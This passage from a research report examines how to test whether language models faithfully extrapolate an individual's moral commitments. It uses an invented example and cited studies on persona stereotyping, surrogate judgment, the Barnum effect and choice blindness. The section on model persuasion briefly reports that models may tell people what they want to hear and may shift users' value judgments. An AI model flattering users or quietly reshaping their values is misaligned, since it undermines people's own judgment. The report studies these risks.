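A view 10 points from the default ends up 6 points from where it should be, while a view 50 points away ends up 30 points off.

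The verdict can also flip. If the default is 80 and a person's view is 20, the model predicts $0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 80 = 56$. If anything above 50 counts as a yes, the model reports a yes for someone who would say no. With this default and these weights, it gets the verdict wrong for everyone whose view lies between 5 and 50, and right for everyone above 50. To get the verdict right for the person at 20, the model would have to give the evidence about them a weight above 0.5.

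A weight of 0.4 can be statistically correct when the record contains only one unreliable sign of an unusual view, but people who really hold the view still get a prediction of 56 on average. A second independent sign would raise the correct weight to about 0.57 and lower the prediction to about 46.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss uncommon commitments. If 95 people in 100 would say yes, a model that always answers yes is 95% accurate but wrong about all five people who would say no.

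### Rare everywhere or rare in one group

Ruth's view that a promise to the dead is as binding as any other is probably rare in the population. In the invented ratings for Anna, Ben and Carol, the average person thought it much less wrong to break a promise to a dead friend (30) than to a living one (80).

Other views are unusual only for the person's group. Suppose adults in general average 80 on accepting contraception, priests average 30, and a priest who sees nothing wrong with it is at 75. A model that gives his record a weight of 0.4 and starts from the general average predicts 78, which is close. If the prompt includes his job and the model starts from the average for priests, it predicts 48 and gets his verdict wrong. Removing the demographic facts from the prompt would improve the prediction for the priest but not for Ruth, so a tester should run the extrapolation both with and without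 them.

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites direct evidence of the priest's problem. Models sometimes replaced a persona's assigned position with a stereotypical attitude for its demographic group. Jang and colleagues found a similar problem in Korean personas before any debate began. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. The personas also misrepresented the differences between groups. Where one group in the survey favoured a position more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. A model may therefore pull the priest towards a view that priests don't hold.

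*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that a simulation built on a fixed profile, however detailed, cannot reproduce how a person differs from their group's typical response. That seems too strong for survey answers, since the full records in the mega-study added a little to what demographics could predict. The claim is more plausible for how a person's behaviour changes between situations, which is the paper's main subject.

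Views that are rare everywhere can disappear even earlier, when a model condenses interviews into a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarize opinions written by 3,000 Americans on ten public questions, and found that the summaries consistently under-represented minority views. However, the summaries were scored by a small model whose scores correlated at only about 0.48 with the human ratings it was trained on, and they covered many people rather than one. Still, *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a summary can suppress minority views and remain similar in meaning to one that includes them. Measuring the overall similarity between Ruth's record and her profile could therefore miss the loss of her view on promises.

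### Moral disputes that divide people

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 moral disputes. These came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o mini rewrote each post, and the researchers kept only those that it never recognized as coming from the forum, to reduce the risk that models had memorized the verdicts. They asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then calculated

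$$\Delta = \big|\text{share of people who found the action acceptable} - \text{share of model answers that did}\big|$$

The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap for the GPT models rose to about 0.34 when people were almost evenly divided.

Some of that rise is built into the measure. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. The GPT models had smaller gaps than this on the closest disputes, though even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable". A small gap wouldn't show that a model can predict who dissents, only that it gives the minority verdict about as often as people do.

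The reasons differed more clearly. Russo and colleagues extracted the values from every written explanation and sorted them into 60 types. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most frequent made up only 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appeared on both top-ten lists, so the models favoured values that people also use and neglected most of the others. Neither list includes loyalty or keeping one's word, though honesty and integrity come close. One person might rely on a few values, so a narrow range isn't a fault in a single extrapolation, but it is a fault if the extrapolations for Ruth, Maureen and Daniel all draw on the same ten.

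For each verdict, the researchers then drew a short, weighted list from the values people tend to mention on that topic and told the model to judge by it. The gap fell to 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for a panel that pooled several models without such lists. On the most divisive disputes, it fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most frequent values now made up 51.3% of mentions. Lists built from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement, so the benefit didn't come just from varying the prompt. A record that Ruth "values loyalty" may likewise help much less than a record of what she thinks she owes to the dead.

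These lists came from human explanations in the same dataset and described what people in general say about a topic. The result shows that models can act on a less common value when someone gives it to them, which is easier than finding it in three hours of interviews.

### Predicting individuals from what they have said

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict some of a person's values from their others. Its dataset, IndieValueCatalog, turns about 93,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 of a person's statements, then chose which statement that person would make on each of 39 other questions. The models of the time were right in 55–65% of cases.

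| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide, for everyone | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training on other people's answers | 74.7% |

Predicting the world's most common answer for everyone always misses uncommon answers, yet this method beat GPT-4o with 200 statements. The last two methods did much better, but a vote among similar people would still miss any view that is unusual among people who otherwise resemble Ruth. To test a method on uncommon views, a tester should score it separately on the questions where a person disagrees with the majority. A model could score well on these by predicting disagreement everywhere, so the tester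 should also check how many of the disagreements it predicted were real.

Accuracy also varied between groups, as it did in the mega-study. Jiang and colleagues measured this variation as the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, averaged over 13 demographic traits. One version of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B were both 63.7% accurate overall, but the standard deviation was 2.87 points for GPT-4o and 1.94 for Llama. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did best on people from Oceania and worst on South Americans. Training raised its accuracy by 12.5 points for people from Oceania and 18.2 points for South Americans.

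Part of this inequality may come from how much people in each group agree. The Oceania sample consisted entirely of New Zealanders, whose answers were more alike than those from other continents, so even always predicting the region's majority answer would be right more often for them. Comparing a model's accuracy for each group with the accuracy of always predicting that group's majority answer would separate the two explanations.

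Later results are not much better when the record doesn't cover a topic. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had models write a profile of each of 480 survey respondents, one area of life at a time. When the profile covered the relevant answers, a model could reproduce 90.8% of them. A reply counted as correct if it fell in the same general range as the person's. When the researchers left out a whole area, such as religion, accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for lists of statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog.

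About 9% of people's answers were lost even though the profile writer had seen them, and over 20% were lost for economic values. For areas left out of the profile, accuracy was lower where people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.58). Removing the demographic facts lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in these areas, compared with 0.2 when the answers were available. Models apparently rely on a person's demographic group mainly when the record lacks the relevant answers, which is when a view unusual for that group is most likely to be missed. Wang and colleagues also warn that safety training may prevent models from faithfully simulating people with extreme moral views.

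### Matching verdicts with different reasons

A model can reach the person's verdict for different reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments he didn't provide. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models rated the doctor's moral character and motives from 1 to 6. The models broadly agreed with people about which choices showed better character.

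The table shows how ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from a sample of 125 people.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

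People saw a whistleblowing doctor as more dutiful and somewhat more hostile, but no more eager to help others. All five models described the doctor as wanting to help. In four of them, hostility was also less closely linked to bad character than in people's answers.

The evidence comes from one story and group averages, and the analysis wasn't preregistered. The models also judged someone else's motives rather than explaining a particular person's decision. But the same thing could easily happen to Ruth. In the invented figures for the land question, most adults lean towards keeping the land, perhaps out of attachment or concern for their children. If a model concludes that Ruth would keep it because it holds her family together, its verdict is right but its explanation leaves out her commitment.

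A new case can show the difference. Suppose Ruth's brothers and children all want her to sell. She should now lean towards selling if her reason was family unity, but if her reason was the promise, their wishes shouldn't release her from it.

### Auditing the commitments one by one

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) checked for a similar loss by having four people score rewritten personas from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the core traits had survived and 1 could mean that a group prototype had replaced the individual. But a single score for the whole text can be high even when the uncommon commitments are gone. If only two of a record's 20 commitments are uncommon, an extrapolation that loses both can still keep 90% of the total.

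An audit of individual commitments takes three steps:

1. List the commitments in the record before reading the extrapolation, and note the passage that supports each one. The prompt in *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present their values, is a useful model because it distinguishes a value that never came up from one the person rejects, and rates the strength of the evidence separately.
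2. Mark the uncommon ones, comparing each with survey answers from the whole population and from the person's group. Where no survey exists, asking 50 people gives a rough idea. If 10% of the population shares the view, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.
3. Find each commitment in the extrapolation and decide what happened to it. It is *kept* if it has the same content and force, *softened* if "must" has turned into "would prefer", *reinterpreted* if similar words now mean something else, and *dropped* if the extrapolation ignores or contradicts it.

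Here is the audit for Ruth, applied to the reply that recommended a partial sale. Some details of her record are new inventions.

| Commitment | Evidence in the record | How common | In the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to the dead binds like any other | She says so, and she kept her husband's workshop | Rare among adults | Reinterpreted |
| Serious decisions are hers alone | She retired and moved house without consulting anyone | Common among adults, rare in her group | Dropped |
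| Care for someone dying can outweigh a promise | She broke a promise to stay with a patient | Common | Dropped |
| Giving to strangers is good | She donates every month | Common | Kept |

The reply turns Ruth's duty to keep the land into a wish to "honour your father's memory", which she can satisfy by keeping half of it. It also has her talk the decision through with her family, as women of her age and region usually do. The third row contains Ruth's own best reason for selling, so a reply that treated her promise as binding might still recommend a sale. But it would have to say that she would be breaking her word and explain why the children's lives justify that. Because the model's reply reinterprets the promise, it doesn't address whether breaking it is justified.

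Two people should mark the table independently. People can usually recognize a value in a choice when they know what to look for. In a check for *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), participants who knew which value a user preferred picked the option expressing it in 91% of 200 trials. An AI judge is riskier. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose models' ratings never correlated above 0.4 with people's. A judge with the same defaults as the extrapolating model may also count a softened commitment as preserved.

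### Removing one commitment

An extrapolation can quote a commitment accurately without using it. To check whether it was used, the tester deletes the commitment from the record and runs the extrapolation again. For Ruth, the tester deletes both her statement about promises and the workshop story, for the same reason that an edited record has to be consistent.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that replacing a sentence of regret with one of self-justification flipped 11% of verdicts. The tester therefore needs a control again, this time a version of the record with an irrelevant passage of similar length removed. Suppose the model averages 33 with Ruth's full record, 46 without the promise and 35 without a passage about hymns. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 and each average comes from 20 runs, the difference between two averages has a standard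 error of about 3. The 13-point shift is then clear evidence that the promise affects the answer, while the 2-point shift could be chance.

If deleting the promise doesn't change the answer, the model may have mentioned the promise without using it. But Ruth might also have a second reason that is enough on its own, such as having promised a neighbour that he could graze his sheep there for life. Deleting either promise alone would then leave the answer unchanged, so the tester has to delete both. Deleting a commitment might also change the answer even though the extrapolation never mentions it. The explanation then leaves out something that affected the conclusion, so reading it wouldn't show Ruth what to correct.

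### When a commitment should go

Reflection sometimes rightly leads a person to give up a commitment. The first check is whether the commitment itself is gone or only what it required in this case. A letter from Ruth's father releasing her from the promise might free her to sell, but she could still believe that promises to the dead are binding. An extrapolation that drops that belief because of the letter has removed too much.

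To drop Ruth's commitment because it rests on a false belief, a model needs evidence that the belief is false, that she holds it, and that the commitment depends on it. Suppose Ruth's promise is dropped because the model infers that she thinks her father is watching over the land, and that she would let the promise go if she knew the dead can't watch anything. Nobody can check whether the dead can watch over land as they could check the price of a bed net. The model may also have attributed the belief to Ruth from a guess about elderly churchgoers. Even if she does hold the belief and it is false, she might think she would owe her father just as much if death were the end of him. The model would have better evidence that the promise depends on the belief if Ruth gave the belief as her reason, or if she had once dropped a similar promise when she lost the belief behind it.

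The claim that Ruth would give up the commitment after hearing more arguments is a prediction about her, so the best evidence is how she has responded to those arguments or similar ones. Other people's views may also deserve some weight, because if most people abandon a view once they examine it, someone who has never examined it may do the same. But people with unusual views have often had to defend them, so they may already have heard the usual objections and not been persuaded.

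A deliberation study could measure which effect is larger by counting how often participants give up common and uncommon commitments. Researchers would have to ask each question several times beforehand, because noise alone tends to move unusual answers back towards the average. If a model predicted that participants would give up half of their uncommon commitments and they gave up 15%, the model would be dropping far too many.

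Without such a study, a tester can check whether the model holds common views to the same standard as uncommon ones. Maureen's view that a promise ends with the person who received it also rests on beliefs, perhaps that nobody can wrong someone who no longer exists. If the model questions Ruth's belief in most runs and Maureen's in almost none, it is probably treating the common view as needing no defence.

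## Asking the person and handling gaps that stay open

Asking Ruth to read her extrapolation takes less work than editing records and recruiting outside judges, and she knows things about herself that no judge does. Nobody should act on her supposed values without hearing from her. But her feeling that the text sounds right is weak evidence that it is, unless the tester asks her in a way that lets her reject it.

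### Recognizing yourself in a text written for everyone

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about interests and ambitions and promised each a personality sketch. A week later, every student received a typed page with their name on it. All the pages contained the same 13 statements, which Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One of them was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

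The students rated how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics on a scale of 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen gave it a 4, and five gave it less. The average was 4.26. Psychologists have repeated the experiment many times and call the result the Forer effect or the Barnum effect.

Forer also had the students mark each statement as true, false or uncertain. They accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average, and he concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgments of single statements do. But checking claims one at a time helps only if the claims could be false of someone. All but one student accepted the line about self-criticism, while only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. The students' approval of the sketch also carried over to the questionnaire that had supposedly produced it. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2,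 but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

He explained that nearly everybody has nearly every trait to some degree, and that people differ in how strong each trait is. The partial-sale reply benefits from the same thing, because Ruth and Maureen would both agree that they want to honour their fathers and help others. They differ in how they weigh one against the other, which the reply doesn't specify.

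A short calculation shows how little an approving answer is worth. Suppose Ruth would approve of a truly personal extrapolation 90% of the time. In Forer's class, 34 of the 39 students (87%) gave the generic sketch at least a 4. If Ruth is as generous as they were, her approval multiplies the odds that the text is personal by

$$\frac{0.90}{0.87} \approx 1.03$$

A tester who began at even odds would end at about 51%. That figure is probably too pessimistic about Ruth, since Forer's students trusted their teacher and had no reason to suspect a trick. Forer also didn't give a comparison group real individual sketches, which might have scored even higher.

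### Defending an answer you didn't give

Asking Ruth to explain why the extrapolation fits her seems like an improvement. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested how reliable such explanations are. The researchers asked 160 people in Sweden to rate on a paper form how much they agreed with moral statements, including one that the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

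The experimenters had rigged the form. When people turned the page, a slip carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing versions with the opposite meaning underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had agreed with surveillance now appeared to have opposed it. The experimenters then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them.

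People missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. About half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

People would probably notice a reversed promise to a dying father more readily than a reversed opinion about internet surveillance, and some people may have noticed the change but been too polite to mention it. Still, if people can produce good reasons for a view they rejected minutes ago, Ruth could produce good reasons for the partial sale. Her explanation is useful mainly when the tester can compare it with reasons she gave before she saw the text.

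### How models change the views they are asked about

An extrapolation can also change Ruth's mind. Her approval would then be sincere, but it would show only that the extrapolation had persuaded her.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how much ordinary conversations with a model change people's views on policy. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans rated a set of policy proposals, talked to one of six models, and rated the proposals again. There were 65 proposals in all, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead, as a control. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, and the policy conversations lasted about ten minutes.

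Around 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on political questions and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. These averages count shifts in either direction and include the ordinary variation in people's answers, so the models' own effect was smaller.

Some of this influence may be good for people. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, including America in One Room. The control group showed no such pattern. However, unlike those polls, the conversations with models didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, but didn't test this.

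The six models also influenced people in much the same way, with no significant differences overall. If Ruth discusses the land with one model and checks the conclusion with another, she may be hearing the same case twice. The study covered policy opinions, so a model might have more or less influence over what someone feels she owes her father.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for influence on personal values in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They couldn't observe anyone's real values, so they measured a *potential* for distorted value judgments, meaning that the user was leaving moral judgments to the model. In mild cases, the user occasionally asks for the model's opinion on values. In moderate cases, the user relies on the model to judge right and wrong, and in severe cases, the user says something like "I only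 trust your ethical guidance."

Another version of Claude sorted the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, which summarizes the study, about 1 conversation in 70 was mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe. These are rates per conversation, not per person, and most had nothing to do with values, including the roughly 40% that were about software.

The researchers found no case in this sample where a value judgment had demonstrably become distorted. Their method could detect a distortion only if the user reported it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted without their noticing has no reason to report it.

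Almost everyone in the flagged conversations had asked for the verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few argued with the answers. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that the person had gone along with a value judgment or action that wasn't theirs, often with regret. So people can regret using a verdict that they liked when they got it.

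### Choosing your own extrapolation from a line-up

These studies suggest that asking Ruth works better if she commits to an answer before she reads anything, her task is one she can fail, and the tester asks again after the text's influence has had time to fade.

1. Ruth spends a week with the agreed facts and arguments. She then gives her own answer from 0 to 100, her reasons, and anything that would change her mind.
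2. She reads five extrapolations in random order and picks the one she thinks the model wrote for her. The other four belong to women of similar age, background and politics whose commitments differ from hers.
3. She explains her choice and marks anything in the text that is wrong.
4. Four weeks later, she answers the original question again without seeing any of the texts.

The week has to come first, because otherwise an extrapolation that only repeated Ruth's present opinion would win easily. The tester should also clean the texts as for an outside judge, so that Ruth can't identify hers by looking for mentions of her brothers.

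If all five extrapolations recommend the same compromise, Ruth can only guess which is hers, and she will be right 20% of the time. Forer's students liked their personality sketches, but they could have picked out their own only by chance, because the sketches were identical. If we assume that people recognize a personal extrapolation 70% of the time, a correct choice multiplies the odds that Ruth's is personal by $0.70/0.20 = 3.5$, which raises a tester's estimate from 50% to 78%. If 20 people all guessed, about four would choose correctly, and nine or more would do so only about 1% of the time.

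Ruth might reasonably choose another woman's extrapolation if the two of them reached the same conclusion for similar reasons. She might also pick the most flattering text. To tell these cases apart, the tester can add to the line-up the model's answer for nobody in particular and a version of Ruth's own extrapolation with one commitment reversed, so that the promise ends with her father's death. If she likes the altered version as much as the original, either the promise matters less than it appears from the record or she isn't reading closely.

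Choice blindness is a good reason to test how closely she reads. The tester can warn her that some of the texts contain mistakes, then change one claim in her own extrapolation so that it contradicts her first answer. If she corrects it, her approval of the other claims is stronger evidence. If she defends it, the tester should show her the original and not count her explanation as support.

The last step needs a fresh answer because people's memories of their earlier answers are unreliable. Three weeks after his experiment, when the students already knew about the trick, Forer asked 32 of them what rating they had given the sketch. Eight remembered a lower rating than they had given, and none remembered a higher one.

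Suppose Ruth first answers 10, reads an extrapolation that puts her at 33, and immediately answers 28. If she answers 11 four weeks later, the text changed her answer only temporarily. If she still answers 28, she may have learned something true about herself, or the text may have persuaded her of a view she wouldn't have reached alone.

A tester can estimate how much of people's movement towards an extrapolation of their values comes from ordinary persuasion and how much from its fit with the person. The tester tells all participants that the text may not be theirs, then gives half of them their own extrapolation and the other half another person's. If people move 12 points towards their own and 9 towards a stranger's, most of the movement is ordinary persuasion, and only the extra 3 points can come from the fit.

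### A question aimed at the gap

Once the tester knows what the extrapolation is missing, the easiest way to fill the gap is usually to ask the person. For Ruth, the largest gap is whether helping children she will never meet could justify breaking her word, as helping a dying patient once did. A poor question would be "Could you honour your father by using part of the land to save lives?", because it already contains the model's compromise. A better question changes one feature of something she has done: "If the patient had been in another country and you could only have helped by telephone, would you still have broken your promise to your sister?"

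A model can help choose what to ask. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a model judge new cases as a particular person would, and scored its uncertainty about each one as

$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}|$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities it gave to the two possible judgments. A split of 55% to 45% gives an uncertainty of 0.9, and a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.1. The system then asked the person about the case with the highest score.

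Asking the person only about claims the model is unsure of works well when the model's confidence matches its accuracy. It fails when a strong default makes the model confident about the views of a person who disagrees with that default. The tester should therefore also ask about any claim that would reverse the recommendation if it were false, even if the model seems sure of it.

### What guided reflection has achieved

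Sometimes Ruth won't have an answer. She may never have thought about distance, and a quick reply would give the tester a number she had barely considered. Giubilini and colleagues describe an environmentalist who wants a small carbon footprint but whose family lives a flight away. This person may not know whether the footprint or seeing family matters more until they have to decide. A model can help by asking questions and leaving the conclusion to them.

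Blair and colleagues tested a dialogue of this kind with 30 university participants. In the first study, 21 of them taught a model what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple computer world where agents pick apples in one another's orchards. The participants judged a few examples and explained their judgments. The model then guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others, and the participants said whether these mattered. In the second study, the other nine did the same for dilemmas about self-driving cars.

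After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers checked how well the model predicted the labels it hadn't learned from. For comparison, a second version had the examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue.

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
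| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue did best on respect, where people disagreed most. A network that pooled everyone's answers did no better than guessing there, because people barely shared a definition for it to learn. People agreed more about the cars, and both networks beat the dialogue. But the networks had 30 labelled examples from each person, while the dialogue used four in the first study and six in the second.

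The model's predictions may have improved partly because participants had adopted criteria it proposed, so the improvement isn't clearly a gain in self-knowledge. Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the model's suggestions, and everybody labelled the scenarios after the dialogue. The second study was also very small, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is now old.

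A more cautious design leaves out the suggestions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and help people think about a policy for seven minutes. It asked what they believed, which parts they knew and which they assumed, and how someone on the other side might reason. It told people who wanted facts to look them up. Other participants answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an irrelevant video. All 1,173 participants then discussed the policy in groups of three.

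Groups that had reflected with the model had better discussions than either comparison group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They gave more developed reasons and showed more respect for counterarguments. The model that guided the reflection also scored the discussions, which could have biased the scores towards its own style. The researchers did check the scores against another model and a sample of human ratings.

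Li and colleagues found that people who reflected with the model changed their opinions right afterward, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion. The study didn't measure whether anyone understood their own values better. Even a model that only asks questions can affect when people change their minds, and perhaps what they change them to. If Ruth reflects with such a model, the tester should record her view before and after, keep the whole conversation, and have some people answer the same questions on paper.

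### Ranges and refusals

If the gap remains open, an extrapolation can include several answers, each with its assumptions. In the earlier example, Ruth ended up at about 5 under six of the ten reasonable ways of reflecting and at about 70 under the other four. A single range from 0 to 75 would cover nearly all of them, but it would make 40 look likely even though none of the ten landed near it. It is more useful to write "About 5 if only people in front of you can outweigh a promise, about 70 if distance makes no difference", which also shows Ruth what she would have to decide.

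Ranges need their own test, because a range from 0 to 100 is never wrong. A standard score for an 80% range with lower end $l$ and upper end $u$ adds a penalty when the true answer $x$ falls outside it:

$$\text{score} = (u-l) + 10 \times \text{distance from } x \text{ to the range}$$

Lower scores are better. If Ruth's reflective answer turns out to be 5, a range of 0 to 20 scores 20, a range of 0 to 100 scores 100, and a range of 30 to 50 scores 270. Over many people, about 80% of the reflective answers should fall inside their ranges. When there are several conditional answers, the tester first asks which assumption the person accepts and then scores the answer that goes with it.

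A model can also decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer would cost $C$, no answer would cost $A$, and a right answer would cost nothing. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering is better when $(1-p)C < A$, so

$$p > 1 - \frac{A}{C}$$

If wrongly selling the land is ten times as bad as getting no advice, the model should be more than 90% sure before it recommends a sale. If the person is only deciding whether to lease the land for a year, a mistake might be twice as bad as no advice, and being 50% sure would be enough.

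The value of $p$ should come from tests on other people, not from the model's confidence. Reports should also state how often the model declined to answer, because a model that answers only easy questions will look accurate. If it declines mostly for people with uncommon commitments, it is useful only to people whose values it would have guessed anyway.

### An extrapolation for Ruth with its sources marked

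Here is what a finished extrapolation might look like. *Stated* means the claim is in Ruth's record. *Inferred* means it follows from parts of the record that the text names. *Supplied* means it came from the model.

> You promised your father that you would keep the land (stated), and you believe that a promise to the dead binds like any other (stated), so selling would break your word (inferred from those two statements). Leasing the land to a farmer probably wouldn't, since you let your husband's workshop to a carpenter and felt you had kept your promise to him (inferred from the workshop). You once stayed with a dying patient even though it meant breaking a promise to your sister (stated), so you think some things outweigh a promise (inferred from that choice). Selling the land would pay for many bed nets (supplied, and you can check the price). Your record doesn't show whether distant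 children have the same claim on you as a patient in front of you. If they don't, you would probably keep the land. If they do, you might sell all of it, knowing that you were breaking your word (both inferred, given those assumptions). You could also lease it and give away the rent (supplied, as an option you haven't mentioned). This assumes that you would think it over for a week (supplied) and decide alone, as you did when you retired and when you moved house (inferred from those decisions).

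Unlike the partial-sale reply, this one contains several claims Ruth could reject. Leasing the land is also a compromise, and a model might suggest it for the same reason it suggests partial sales. Leasing has some support in her record, but she hasn't chosen it, so the label matters.

The labels are only useful if somebody can check them, so every stated claim needs to cite a passage in the record, and every inferred claim needs to list its premises. If even one moral premise is supplied, the conclusion is supplied too, even if all the other premises are Ruth's own. For instance, "you would sell, because a life matters more than a field" can't count as inferred unless she has said or shown that she believes a life matters more than a field.

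A model may mislabel its own additions, since it has no special access to where a sentence came from, so a second reader with the record should mark the text independently. The tester can then delete every moral claim the model supplied and see whether the recommendation still follows. This would leave the partial-sale reply with no support for selling part and keeping part, but the two conditional answers in the version above would still follow.

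The same text without its labels would read more smoothly and would probably persuade Ruth more. That is another reason to keep the labels in the version she sees as well as in the tester's files.

### When nobody can ask the person

Doctors have long dealt with gaps that the person can't fill. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, many legal systems ask a relative to make a *substituted judgment*, choosing what the patient would have chosen. Relatives have far richer evidence than any written record provides. Giubilini and colleagues point out that close friends may see patterns in someone's behaviour that the person has missed.

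Surrogates make many mistakes when predicting which treatments a patient would want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients who could speak for themselves said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

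*Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomized trial with 401 older outpatients and their chosen surrogates. Some surrogates could read the patient's written instructions, and some also had a planned discussion about them with the patient. Neither approach made the surrogates' predictions of the patient's treatment preferences significantly more accurate. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a longer record will be enough, although the instructions may not have covered the particular treatments in the questions.

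Part of surrogates' error is projection. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions about Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) compared surrogates' predictions with the patients' wishes and the surrogates' own, and found that the predictions were closer to the surrogates' own. This is the human form of substitution, and a tester could measure it the same way as a model's default, by asking surrogates for their own choice in a separate session.

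Projection is often a sensible way to guess, because spouses and siblings tend to agree about a lot. Relatives like Ruth's brother and Maureen's daughter would each project their own wishes, so their errors would partly cancel out across many patients. But if hospitals everywhere used one model, its default would bias the guesses about every patient in the same direction.

The item-mean baseline also has a medical counterpart. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) found that predicting the most common choice for every patient was about as accurate as asking the patients' chosen surrogates. Encouraged by this result, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical tool that would estimate a patient's choice from what similar patients want.

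In *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, Sharadin (2018) argues that it is wrong to base a patient's treatment on group statistics, as such tools do. His reason is similar to why a court wouldn't convict a spectator of sneaking into a stadium just because most of the crowd had done so, even if the odds of guilt were high. In this report's terms, relying on the tool means treating a group stereotype as the patient's wish.

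Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded to this kind of worry in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed adapting a language model to the individual patient, using material such as emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions. The model's predictions would then rest on the patient's own reasons, and could be available when no relative is.

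Critics doubt that most people write much about ventilators in their emails, and where they haven't, the model may fall back on its defaults. A more basic objection is that predicting a choice isn't the same as making one, so even an accurate tool wouldn't give patients back their authority. Some also fear that hospitals would push grieving families aside.

Defenders can answer that relatives don't give patients back their authority either, and that the tool could advise families without replacing them. They can add that surrogates find these decisions distressing and might welcome help. The doubt about evidence is the hardest to answer by argument, because it depends on how well the tool works. Researchers could settle much of it by testing whether the tool predicts the choices of patients who can still speak more accurately than their relatives do, and more accurately than guessing the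 most common choice. The second test may be harder to pass, as the digital-twin studies found.

Even a successful test would only measure what patients say now about imagined illnesses, so 68% isn't a benchmark for extrapolation. It does show that people who have known someone for decades can still have many gaps in their knowledge of that person.

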